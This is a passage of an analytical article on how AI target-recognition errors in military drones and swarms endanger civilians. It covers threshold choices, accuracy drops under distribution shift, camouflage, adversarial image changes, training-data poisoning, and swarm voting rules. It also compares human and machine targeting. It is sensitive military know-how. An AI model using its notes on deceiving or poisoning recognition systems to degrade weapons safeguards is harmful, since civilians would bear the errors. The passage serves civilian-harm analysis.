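| Very high | 12.0 (60%) | 0.2 (0.01%) | 98% |

Raising the threshold from the original setting to the very high one spares nearly 20 civilian vehicles but misses seven more military ones. The War Zone points out that armies using the same drone could choose very different settings. One fighting for survival might choose a low threshold to get more attacks, while one under strong pressure to protect civilians might choose a high one. Somebody has to choose the setting before launch, and that choice is partly a decision about how much risk to impose on civilians.

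Real scores may not follow bell curves, which can make high thresholds less useful than they appear in the table. Suppose ten of the civilian vehicles are former army trucks that look exactly like trucks in military service. Any threshold that keeps 60% of the military trucks also keeps, on average, 60% of the former ones. At the very high threshold, the software would flag 12 military vehicles and about six civilian ones, so about a third of its targets would be civilian. A stricter threshold can screen out civilian objects that look only a little like targets, but not ones that look identical to them.

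### When conditions differ from the training data

Recognition software can also lose accuracy because of distribution shift, which occurs when the conditions a model is used in differ from those it was trained on. The best-known military figures come from older systems. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into its first field trial, in the Middle East, Maven's software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people were seen against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

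Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's accuracy fell below 30%.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an experimental US Air Force program that worked well on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from one angle. When the angle changed, the program was right only about 25% of the time. The 90% in the title is the program's confidence in its answers, not a measured success rate. Because the program was highly confident in its wrong answers too, requiring more confidence before accepting an answer would have removed few of them. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

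| System and conditions | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maven, first field trial in the Middle East | About 80% |
| Maven models in Afghanistan | 70% |
| Maven models in the Philippines | 30% |
| Maven overall, in data published in 2024 | About 60% (human analysts: 84%) |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |
| Experimental Air Force program after a change of angle | About 25% |

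These figures come from older models, and newer ones may do considerably better. They show how far performance can fall when only the background, the weather or the viewing angle changes. They don't measure how many civilians the software would have endangered, because "accuracy" combines missed targets with false positives. In the town with 20 military and 1,980 civilian vehicles, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but would miss every military vehicle.

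Current systems still have this problem. Scaleout warns that a model that is never updated will get worse as it meets Arctic conditions, camouflage or new types of target. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city.

Battle damage is another form of shift. Manson says Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022. *Point, click, destroy* adds that Maven struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The attacker loses nothing if the software misses a wreck, but if it mistakes the wreck for a working tank, the drone may strike people who have come to recover the dead. The War Zone suggests that software could look for moving vehicles to avoid wrecks, but most moving vehicles in a town are civilian.

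Civilian objects can change as well. Suppose ambulance crews near the front weld metal cages to the roofs of their vehicles as protection against drones, as soldiers do with tanks. A network that learned to associate cages with armoured vehicles might flag these ambulances as military targets. Its developers could have tested it on thousands of ordinary ambulances without discovering the problem.

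A modest loss of accuracy can matter a lot where there are many civilians. If rain reduced the detector's success rate on military vehicles from 95% to 70% and raised its false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, it would flag 14 military and 59 civilian vehicles in the town. The share of flagged vehicles that were military would fall from 49% to 19%.

Retraining can fix some of this. In 2022, the Americans gathered new satellite pictures and pressed their contractors for better algorithms, which were sometimes retrained overnight. Maven then began to find Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv. Scaleout's system lets units train models on their own drones' recordings and share the resulting updates without sharing the recordings. This could shorten the time a model is out of date. But someone still has to label the new pictures correctly, and each new version needs its own testing.

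### Deliberate deception

An enemy will adapt to the software. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, and the law of war permits both. Camouflage makes software miss real targets, and decoys make it report false ones. Small changes to a picture can also make a neural network misclassify it. Kallenborn mentions research in which such changes made networks confuse an aircraft with a dog. But changes that work on a digital file may fail on a real object filmed from several angles by a moving camera, so this research does not show how often an enemy could exploit the weakness in battle.

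An enemy may also interfere with training data. Defense One's *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, a reprint of the article about the Air Force test, presents the test as a reminder that false data can mislead AI. Armies that retrain models faster on battlefield pictures have less time to notice misleading ones.

Automatic targeting in Ukraine captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets that are not hidden. His company has an operator make the final decision to strike, to prevent harm to civilians.

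Missed military targets can also endanger civilians, because an army that misses half of its targets has a reason to lower the detector's threshold, which increases false positives on civilian vehicles. Suppose camouflage reduces the detector's success on military vehicles from 95% to 45%. If scores still follow bell curves of the same width, the army could get back to 95% only by accepting false positives on about 29% of civilian vehicles, or about 570 vehicles in the town. No sensible commander would knowingly accept this in a town, but a smaller reduction in the threshold could look reasonable on a front where commanders think few civilians remain.

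Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones makes them even harder to identify. If soldiers travel in ordinary white vans, a camera cannot tell their vans from the others. Unless the attacker has other information, such as where a particular van came from, it can only ignore white vans or classify them as targets.

### What recent tests included

Recognition software can now guide a drone to find and strike a vehicle without human help. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a January 2026 demonstration in Sweden, in which a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors used Scaleout's software. After someone pressed a button to start it, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, detected and located several potential targets, and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission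 took less than 320 seconds, and the drone did all the processing on board.

People had set the mission's parameters, including the type of vehicle to engage, and a pilot stood by to take over. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn. The demonstration is good evidence that one drone can choose among several objects without a radio link. None of these accounts mentions civilian vehicles among those objects, so the armoured vehicle's high ranking does not show how the software would have treated a school bus.

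Scaleout reports similar results from a flight in Arctic conditions, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration. At −18°C, a drone found targets and then pursued them without an operator's involvement, even when it briefly lost sight of them. Heavy fog made detection harder. The targets were all military: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The drone estimated their positions to within one or two metres, but that precision would not protect a civilian lorry that the software mistook for a launcher. Scaleout gives no false positive rate.

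*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the September 2026 trial of drones from seven companies, which used the 500-metre lock-on rule mentioned earlier. Each drone flew two kilometres and had to detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, then hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the target in at least two of up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

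Hitting a moving vehicle is a demanding test of detection and steering, and the high pass rate is impressive, but three attempts are too few to measure reliability well. A drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time would have a 90% chance. The trial also doesn't appear to have tested whether drones can tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The ministry's description mentions a single target and no civilian vehicles, so a drone that attacked the first vehicle it saw could have passed. This matters less when a person picks the target, and the ministry says a person still decides on each strike.

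The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. This shows that Ukraine was using the technology far more, or more effectively, but the figure doesn't include failed strikes. Scientific American notes that armed forces generally don't publish data on how well AI weapons perform in battle.

Software may come closest to reliable target recognition when the targets are in the air. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* describes an interceptor from MaXon Systems that has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. After an operator selects a target and orders the strike, the interceptor flies to it, identifies it as a Shahed-type attack drone and locks on. Few civilian objects in the sky over Kharkiv resemble a Shahed, so something that looks like one is probably a military target.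 Good results against Shaheds therefore do not show that software can tell military trucks from civilian ones on a busy road.

Vision models are also improving, so their past failures are a poor guide to how they will perform in the future. Scientific American reported in 2024 that algorithms had outperformed human experts in annual tests of rapid image recognition for almost a decade. The Ukrainian developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk, quoted in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, says that a computer-guided system can see a target sooner than a person can. That is plausible, especially if the person has been watching a screen for hours. But his claim is about finding objects quickly, and a system that finds more objects also has more of them to classify as military or civilian.

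Larger models may help software judge targets. TechSpot reports that in a closed military test in California, a start-up called Scout AI used a model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to plan an attack. Models with about ten billion parameters ran on a ground vehicle and on drones, and the system located and destroyed a target. Even at one byte per parameter, each smaller model would take up about ten gigabytes, more than 900 times as much as the network that Scaleout uses most. A model of that size could in principle take account of an object's surroundings, such as stretchers beside a truck, where a small detector would report only the truck. But TechSpot does not describe the system choosing between lawful and unlawful targets.

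Engineers could test that choice more cheaply than they could test strikes, because they would not have to arm or fly anything. They could run the software on recorded drone video of ordinary traffic and count how many vehicles it flagged. By the rule of three, the software would have to pass about 31,000 independent civilian vehicles without a false positive to show that it met the rate of one in 10,300 that the town required. A busy road can carry that many in a few days. The footage would have to include rain, snow, dusk, damaged vehicles and ambulances with cages on their roofs, and the engineers would have to repeat the test after every software update.

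## How does one drone's error spread through a swarm?

If one drone in a swarm mistakes a civilian van for a military truck, that drone could attack alone, all the drones could attack, or the swarm could hold fire. The outcome depends on the composition rule, which is how the swarm combines individual drones' readings into one decision about whether to attack.

### Rules for combining readings

Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, describes the first three rules below in *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026). Designers could also use either of the last two.

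- Unanimity: the group attacks only if every drone's own reading passes its threshold.
- Collective success: planners send many drones, expect to lose some, and count the operation a success if enough of them reach their targets.
- Leadership: one drone coordinates the attack and the rest follow.
- Majority vote: the group attacks if more than half of the drones label the object a target.
- Any one suffices: a single drone's report sends the whole group.

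Collective success is a standard for the whole operation. It doesn't specify how much evidence a drone needs before it attacks, so designers have to add a second rule for that. In the simplest design, each drone attacks based on its own reading.

In a system that the Russian state arms company Rostec tested in 2026, one drone's detection is nearly enough to trigger a strike by the whole group. According to Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), a Russian state media report, one operator controls up to ten drones. The first drone to detect a target alerts the others, and they strike together. A Vietnamese report on the same test, Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*, adds that the operator first confirms the target. That confirmation is the only step in the process Rostec describes that would keep one drone's mistake from sending up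 to ten drones to attack the wrong target.

Designers choose the composition rule long before the swarm flies. Oktenli points out that a commander cannot find a human decision afterwards if the design never required one. He wants lawyers to review the rule in advance.

### Nine drones and one van

Suppose nine drones examine the same civilian van, and each has a 5% chance of labelling it a military truck. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone errs is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

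A majority vote among nine drones goes wrong only if at least five err at once. If each drone has a 5% chance of error, independent of the others, the chance of exactly k errors is C(9,k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k drones out of nine. Adding the results for five through nine errors gives about 0.003%, or one in 30,000.

Now suppose that all nine drones share one reading in 30% of cases, and that their errors are independent in the other 70%. A shared reading is wrong 5% of the time, which makes all nine votes wrong. The majority is then wrong in about 1.5% of all cases (0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.003%). That is some 450 times as often as when all errors were independent, even though each drone is just as accurate.

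| Rule | Chance of attacking the van, independent errors | Chance with 30% shared readings | Drones that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone acts on its own reading | 37% | 27% | Only those that err |
| Any one suffices | 37% | 27% | All nine |
| Leadership | 5% | 5% | All nine |
| Majority vote | 0.003% | 1.5% | All nine |
| Unanimity | About two in a trillion | 1.5% | All nine |

If the drones' errors are independent, requiring a unanimous vote is far safer than requiring a majority. When the drones share a reading, the two rules are equally risky, because a mistake in that reading produces nine matching votes. Adding drones would not help either. A swarm of 900 that shared its readings in 30% of cases would still attack the van about 1.5% of the time. For a majority vote among nine drones to be wrong only once in 10,000 cases, they could share a reading in only about 0.13% of cases.

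If the nine drones examined all 1,980 civilian vehicles in a town, a majority vote would wrongly select an average of 0.07 vehicles when the drones' errors are independent, but about 30 when they share readings.

The rules also differ in how many drones attack the van by mistake. If the drones err independently, the average is 0.45 when each acts on its own reading and 3.3 when any one report sends all nine.

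The 30% figure is only an illustration. An army could estimate the real share by having several drones examine the same objects and recording how often they are wrong together. Testing each drone separately would not reveal it, because a single drone's error rate is 5% in both cases.

### Why drones make the same mistake

Correlated errors are mistakes that several drones make together. Identical software is one cause, because two drones that run the same neural network on the same picture will normally produce the same label. If they also fly side by side, their pictures are nearly the same, so the second drone's label adds little information.

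Even different networks can make the same errors if they are trained on the same data. If two companies train their networks on the same pictures, and none of them shows an ambulance fitted with a protective cage, both networks may mistake such an ambulance for an armoured vehicle.

Drones in a group also fly in the same weather and light. *BayesCPF* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2025) gives the example of underwater robots that look for bleached coral. When a cloud passes over the reef, the light fades and the robots' image classifiers become less accurate. Smoke or dusk could have the same effect on a group of drones over a town.

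Errors can be correlated even if the drones never exchange messages and each takes its own reading. Suppose the 5% error rate is an average across two groups of civilian vehicles. The drones mislabel 1% of ordinary vehicles, which make up 90% of the traffic, and 41% of the rest, such as vans with long ladders on their roofs. For a van with a ladder, at least five of nine drones would err about 29% of the time, even if each drone erred independently of the others on that van. Over all vehicles, a majority vote would therefore be wrong about 2.9% of the time, nearly twice as often as in the example with shared readings.

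Adding drones would make this particular error less likely, because each drone is still right about such vans more often than not. But if the network mislabelled a type of vehicle 60% of the time, a majority vote among nine drones would be wrong 73% of the time, and a vote among 99 drones would be wrong about 98% of the time.

### How a mistake travels

Under the leadership rule, the leader's mistakes spread through its orders. Oktenli warns that if an enemy misleads the leader, every follower inherits the error. The followers may have good cameras, but the rule gives their readings no weight.

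Engineers can design a swarm to replace a leader that stops working. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes a swarm with a lead robot, the "brain", that reorganises itself after failures and continues with the robots it has left. The tests included simulations with 65 robots in which the brain could be among those that failed. But a leader that mislabels a van keeps flying and transmitting normally, so nothing triggers a replacement.

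A mistake can also spread through a shared map. Suppose the software uses the map to estimate how common military vehicles are in each place. In the town, one vehicle in 100 is military. If a drone recognises 95% of military vehicles and mislabels 5% of civilian ones as military, its report of a military vehicle multiplies the odds that it is one by 95 ÷ 5, or 19. The odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16%. If the map wrongly shows that half of the vehicles on a road are military, the same report produces a probability of 95%. Every drone that uses the map will greatly overestimate the probability that a vehicle on that road is military.

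An enemy could cause such an error on purpose. Oktenli describes an adversary who feeds a swarm an increasingly distorted picture of its surroundings over several weeks. The swarm's records would show consistent readings and high probabilities, because all the readings would rest on the same false information. An investigator would have to check where the information came from as well as what the software did with it.

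Double counting can spread a mistake without any false map or enemy action. Suppose drone A reports a military truck to drone B, B passes the report to C, and C sends it back to A without saying where it came from. If A's software treats the message as a new sighting, it multiplies the odds by 19 again:

| Times the software counts one report | Calculated probability that the vehicle is military |
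|---|---|
| Once | 16% |
| Twice | 78% |
| Three times | 99% |

The calculation would be right if three drones had looked at the vehicle and made independent errors. Here only one drone has looked at it, so the correct figure is still 16%. Designers can prevent this repeated counting by attaching an origin and a time to every report and discarding repeats. That does not remove correlated errors, because two drones with the same network and nearly the same view would send reports with different origins, and the software would count both in full.

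Drones running identical software can make the same mistake even when they have no contact with one another. If one drone mistakes a caged ambulance for an armoured vehicle on Monday, another 100 kilometres away can do the same on Tuesday. Human pilots also share training and prejudices, but a pilot who learns of the first strike can look more carefully the next day. The drones will keep making the error until someone notices it and changes the software.

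### Russia's V2U

The Russian V2U attack drone shows how errors might spread in a swarm with very little communication. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the drone's onboard computer runs a neural network called YOLOv5. The software picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, but those recovered in October and November had no external communication system.

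Without radios, V2Us appear to coordinate by sight. Six or seven can fly in formation at different heights so they can see one another, and if air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. CSIS thinks their cameras may recognise the markings on other drones' wings, but says nobody can confirm this inference. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate did not say whether the V2U could swarm.

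The Straits Times reports more definitely that the markings set the order of attack. That order can break down when a drone loses sight of the one ahead. Suppose seven drones fly in such a chain, and each of the six followers has a 5% chance of losing sight of the drone ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If the second drone loses sight of the leader, the five behind it may follow it out of turn, whereas if the last drone loses sight of the sixth, no others are affected.

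A drone can attack out of turn without misidentifying its target. If every object on the list is a military vehicle, the drones may waste warheads by attacking one twice, but this adds no danger to civilians. The danger to civilians increases if the drone that attacks out of turn also chooses a new target, because the drones behind it may follow it to a van that their own software would have ignored.

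Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who examines recovered drones, reported that seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 and then dived at vehicles and people. From the ground, nobody could tell whether each drone had selected those targets independently or six had followed one. The drones may not have made a recognition error at all. Long War Journal notes that Russia could have programmed the V2U to treat civilian vehicles as targets, since soldiers often use them. If so, all seven drones would have classified the vehicles as targets, and comparing their readings would not have revealed a problem.

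Removing the modem protects the V2U from jamming, but drones without radios cannot stop an error by comparing their readings in a vote, and an operator cannot call them back. Developers also find it harder to learn from mistakes, because they get no pictures from a drone that destroys itself without transmitting. iHLS, a trade publication, reports that Russia updated the V2U's software weekly. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that 30 to 50 V2Us flew each day, so a fault in one version could affect 210 to 350 flights before the next update, even if someone noticed it at once.

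### Experiments with faulty robots

Roboticists long assumed that swarms tolerate faults well, because no single member is essential. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, checked this for a swarm of wheeled robots that moved towards a beacon and surrounded it. They considered how six kinds of fault in a few robots affected five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

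A robot that broke down completely did the least harm, because the others steered around it. The serious faults left robots unable to move but still communicating with the swarm. Their neighbours continued to treat them as members and stayed close, so a few stuck robots could hold back the whole group.

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield measured how much a failed robot delayed a swarm of ten small robots heading for a beacon. If the failed robot had not slowed the others, they would have needed an average of 328 seconds to leave it behind. They needed 387 seconds when it had failed completely, but 879 when only its motors had failed and it kept signalling. When two robots had lost their motors but kept signalling, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs.

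Larger swarms may cope worse with a partly failed robot. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that the time needed to leave one behind grows by about 88 seconds for each robot in the swarm, so a swarm of 40 would need 59 minutes. If each robot runs for an average of eight hours before failing, between four and five more would fail in that time. They assumed that a swarm can tolerate failures in only 10% of its members, or four of the 40, and estimated that a swarm of this size would have a reliability of 50%. If the robots ran three times as long before failing, the largest swarm with 90% reliability would grow from 20 robots to 70.

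The 10% limit comes from trials with ten robots, and armed drones would not necessarily stay together in the same way, so these sizes do not apply directly to them. The difference between dead and partly failed members probably does apply, because a crashed drone stops voting, while one with a dirty lens and a working radio can keep sending false reports to all the others.

Winfield and Nembrini proposed a kind of immune response, in which robots identify faulty neighbours and isolate them, but this is difficult in practice. Shefi and colleagues note that errors in a robot's estimate of its own motion make it unreliable at spotting failed neighbours from their movement. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) adds that isolation removes robots the swarm may need later, and that robots often wear out gradually, leaving no clear moment to exclude them. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) points out that other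 robots often cannot distinguish a fault from an attack. A robot with a dirty sensor and one under enemy control may send the same false reading. The paper's own system lowers the reputation of faulty robots without excluding them, so they can regain influence if they recover.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) achieved much better results against false information in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. "Byzantine" robots are ones that do not behave as intended, because of a fault or an attack. In the experiment, 24 real robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage of white ones, which was 25%. Up to nine of the robots always reported 0%. If the swarm had averaged all the reports, nine false ones would have pulled the result down to about 16%.

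Each robot had to spend digital tokens to submit an estimate. A shared program rejected estimates that were too far from the rest and rewarded robots whose estimates it accepted. The faulty robots therefore ran out of tokens and lost their influence. Even with nine faulty robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, though the swarm took longer to agree.

| Experiment | Swarm | Faulty members | Result |
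|---|---|---|---|
| Bjerknes and Winfield | 10 real robots | 1 (10%) stuck but signalling | Always got away, but slowly |
| Bjerknes and Winfield | 10 real robots | 2 (20%) stuck but signalling | Reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs |
| Strobel and colleagues | 24 real robots | 9 (37.5%) sending false readings | Median error below 2.2 points, slower agreement |

The share of faulty robots a swarm can tolerate depends heavily on the fault. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) gives an example in which 25 simulated robots collected and delivered items. The swarm tolerated two robots that always sent a false location and three that could not communicate, but not even one that could not deliver its items. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that a search-and-rescue swarm reassigned its tasks after some robots failed, but describes its trials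 as representative tests, not a worst-case guarantee.

The system built by Strobel and colleagues works because most of the robots are right. Its filter favors reports that agree, but agreement is a good sign of accuracy only when the robots don't share the same errors. If 18 of 24 drones misclassified a van as a truck because they saw it from the same side, such a filter could reject the reports from the six that had a better view.

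### When every sensor gets worse

Most early research on shared perception assumed that all robots were accurate, or that only a few were faulty. *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022) considered a swarm in which every robot makes mistakes. Suppose 25 of 100 tiles are black, and a robot reads each tile correctly 90% of the time. On average, it reports 22.5 of the black tiles and 7.5 of the white ones as black, or 30 in all. If the robot's software knows its accuracy b, it can correct the total:

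estimated share of black tiles = (reported share + b − 1) ÷ (2b − 1) = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (1.80 − 1) = 0.25

The correction fails if accuracy changes unnoticed. If poor light reduced every robot's accuracy to 70%, each would report about 40 black tiles. Software that still assumed 90% accuracy would estimate that 37.5% of the tiles were black, and averaging over more robots would not help because they would all make the same error.

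Chin and Pinciroli therefore had each robot estimate its own accuracy as it worked, partly by comparing its observations with its neighbours' estimates. Each robot gave more weight to neighbours with higher calculated confidence. It shared only the estimate based on its own observations, so that its report could not come back to it as apparent confirmation. In simulations and tests with real robots, the swarm did about as well as if it had known its sensors' true accuracy, especially when the researchers had correctly assumed how accurate the sensors were at first and how that accuracy would decline. It did less well when black and white tiles were almost equally common.

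The formula is progress on correlated errors, but estimating a proportion is easier than targeting. The formula recovers the correct share of black tiles without identifying which ten of the 100 readings were wrong. A swarm could similarly estimate correctly that 1% of a town's vehicles were military and still attack the wrong ones.

### When several views correct a mistake

A swarm may also catch errors that a lone drone would miss. A ladder on a van may look like a gun barrel from the side but like a ladder from above. A heat sensor may show that a supposed tank has no warm engine. The second view helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first, which may require a different angle, sensor, network or set of training pictures.

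Two independent checks can prevent more wrong selections than nine similar ones. If two readings each have an independent 5% chance of error and both must agree before an attack, they will wrongly select a civilian vehicle 0.25% of the time. Nine drones that share a single reading in 30% of cases will select one 1.5% of the time by majority vote, six times as often. The two checks would still miss about 10% of real targets, assuming each recognises 95%. Neither the two checks nor any number of camera angles would reveal that an army had just returned a borrowed bus to civilian use.

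Disagreement between drones can warn of a mistake. Suppose nine drones attack a vehicle only if at least eight label it military, ignore it if at most one does, and refer every other case to a person. With independent errors, about 7% of civilian vehicles would produce a split vote, and mistaken attacks would be extremely rare. In the town, about 141 civilian vehicles would need review, which would take one person 47 minutes at 20 seconds each. But if 30% of readings were shared, the swarm would still attack about 30 civilian vehicles, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement.

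Requiring more drones to agree also makes the swarm miss more targets. The table shows how often nine drones would attack a real target under each rule, assuming their misses are independent.

| Rule | Clear view (each drone recognises 95% of targets) | Camouflage (each drone recognises 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | More than 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Leadership | 95% | 45% |
| Majority vote | More than 99.9% | 38% |
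| Unanimity | 63% | 0.08% |

When the drones have a clear view, a majority vote finds targets and spares civilians better than a single drone does. When targets are camouflaged, the vote finds fewer of them than one drone would, because each drone is wrong more often than right. An army facing camouflaged targets therefore has a strong reason to switch to the "any one suffices" rule, which is the most likely to turn a single drone's error into an attack by all nine.

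Comparing views also takes time and radio contact. Drones that fly around a truck to see its other side may lose it or come under fire, and their votes may not arrive. In outdoor tests by Phillips and colleagues, drones received only about 60% of the messages they should have. If each vote had an independent 60% chance of arriving, a drone would receive all eight of the others' votes less than 2% of the time, but it would have at least five votes, including its own, about 83% of the time.

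The safest response is to count a missing vote as a vote against attacking, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the swarm. If designers instead accept a majority of the votes that arrive, voting protects less against errors as more messages are lost. With three votes, the majority would be wrong 0.7% of the time even if the drones' errors were independent, more than 200 times as often as with nine.

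## Would machine targeting harm fewer civilians than human targeting?

People also kill civilians by accident, so a swarm could sometimes mistake a van for an army truck and still harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines could identify targets better than the average soldier, that software could help soldiers decide, and that an army can let a drone wait for a clearer view because no soldier dies if the drone is lost. Each claim needs its own test because evidence for one may not support the others.

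### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect robots to behave perfectly in war. He expects them to obey the law of war more reliably than people do, for six reasons:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Its sensors may eventually show more of a battlefield than human eyes can, for example with radar that sees through walls.
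- It has no fear, anger or frustration to cloud its decisions.
- It need not ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects. Arkin thinks this human error helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- Robots working beside soldiers could record and report abuses, which might deter some of them.

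Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq as evidence of human failings. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked civilians or damaged their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

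The survey supports Arkin's point about anger, but it implies that calmer troops mistreated civilians at more than half the rate of angry ones. It did not measure how often soldiers shot at the wrong person, which is the figure needed to compare them with targeting software.

Arkin and his colleagues have also designed software that checks each attack a robot proposes against coded prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks near cultural landmarks. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one of its orders requires the attack. The software then looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians.

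Such a check could stop some unlawful attacks, but it depends on the recognition software's classification of the target. If that software labels an ambulance an armoured vehicle, the check will not apply the rule protecting ambulances, and every drone in the swarm that runs the same software could approve the same attack as lawful. Arkin lists software that can distinguish combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

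### How people choose the wrong target

The most detailed public evidence on human error comes from a 2018 report by Larry Lewis for the US research organisation CNA. Lewis found that about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which troops attacked civilians they believed to be fighters. In many of the other cases, troops attacked a real military target without noticing civilians nearby.

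On 15 May 2011, for example, US soldiers in Kunar province saw figures moving rocks on a ridge near a position that fighters had used to attack them before. The soldiers had come under attack every day the previous week. One figure seemed to have a weapon slung across the back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. Their commander approved an attack, which killed a girl and wounded four others. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and using their scarves to carry it.

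Fear and expectation contributed to this mistake, as Arkin's argument predicts. A drone would have had no reason to hurry, but its software would still have had to tell a sickle from a rifle at a distance.

Soldiers also misidentify their own side. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%. In one case, the software of a Patriot air-defence battery classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator did not check the available tracking data and ordered the launchers into a mode that let the system fire by itself. It fired seconds later, killing the pilot. CNA presents the case mainly as an example of human fallibility, but it equally shows the danger of relying on software to identify targets.

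Better recognition would prevent only some civilian deaths. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists several kinds of mistake besides misidentification in US counterterrorism strikes, including secondary explosions and civilians who entered the area after the weapon's release. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes 12 pathways to civilian harm, based on more than 2,000 incidents. If, for example, misidentification caused half of all civilian casualties and software prevented half of those without adding new errors, total civilian casualties would fall by a quarter.

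The finding that misidentification caused half of the casualties shows that human misidentification is a serious problem, but not how often US forces misidentified targets. The share could be half whether they misidentified one target in 20 or one in 2,000, so it doesn't provide an error rate to compare with a machine's.

### Could a swarm do better than the average soldier?

Even if such a number existed, testing a single drone against it would not be enough. Suppose a person wrongly decides to attack 2% of the civilian vehicles they examine, and a drone wrongly decides to attack 1%. If nine of these drones examine the same vehicle, the swarm's error rate depends on the rule for combining their decisions.

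| Who decides | Chance of attacking a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|
| One person | 2% |
| One drone | 1% |
| Nine drones, any one suffices, independent errors | 8.6% |
| Nine drones, majority vote, 30% shared readings | 0.3% |

A swarm of drones that are each twice as accurate as a person could therefore be either more than four times as dangerous to each civilian vehicle as a person would be, or nearly seven times safer.

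Swarms can also make a version of the mistake that Arkin hopes machines will avoid. A false shared map can mislead drones much as expectations can mislead a human crew, even though drones don't feel fear or stubbornness.

Human targeting can improve too. From 2009, ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, changed how it planned operations. Its troops studied normal civilian activity in an area and placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for bombs and artillery. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that steps like these cut civilian harm by 20% within the first year, and that it continued to fall afterwards. CNA attributes much of this success to troops having to make fewer decisions under pressure, and found that the changes did not appear to hinder the missions. A machine that outperforms soldiers working under poor procedures might therefore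 not outperform them under better ones.

### Software that helps people decide

Some of the benefits that governments expect do not require a machine to choose targets. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW talks, names five ways in which autonomy could reduce civilian harm:

- Munitions could destroy or disable themselves if they no longer serve their purpose.
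- Software could search hours of video and alert commanders to civilians.
- Better models could predict the damage from an attack.
- Automated targeting could make strikes more accurate.
- Robots could reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence.

The United States (2019) later added that such technology could help people investigate and report possible violations.

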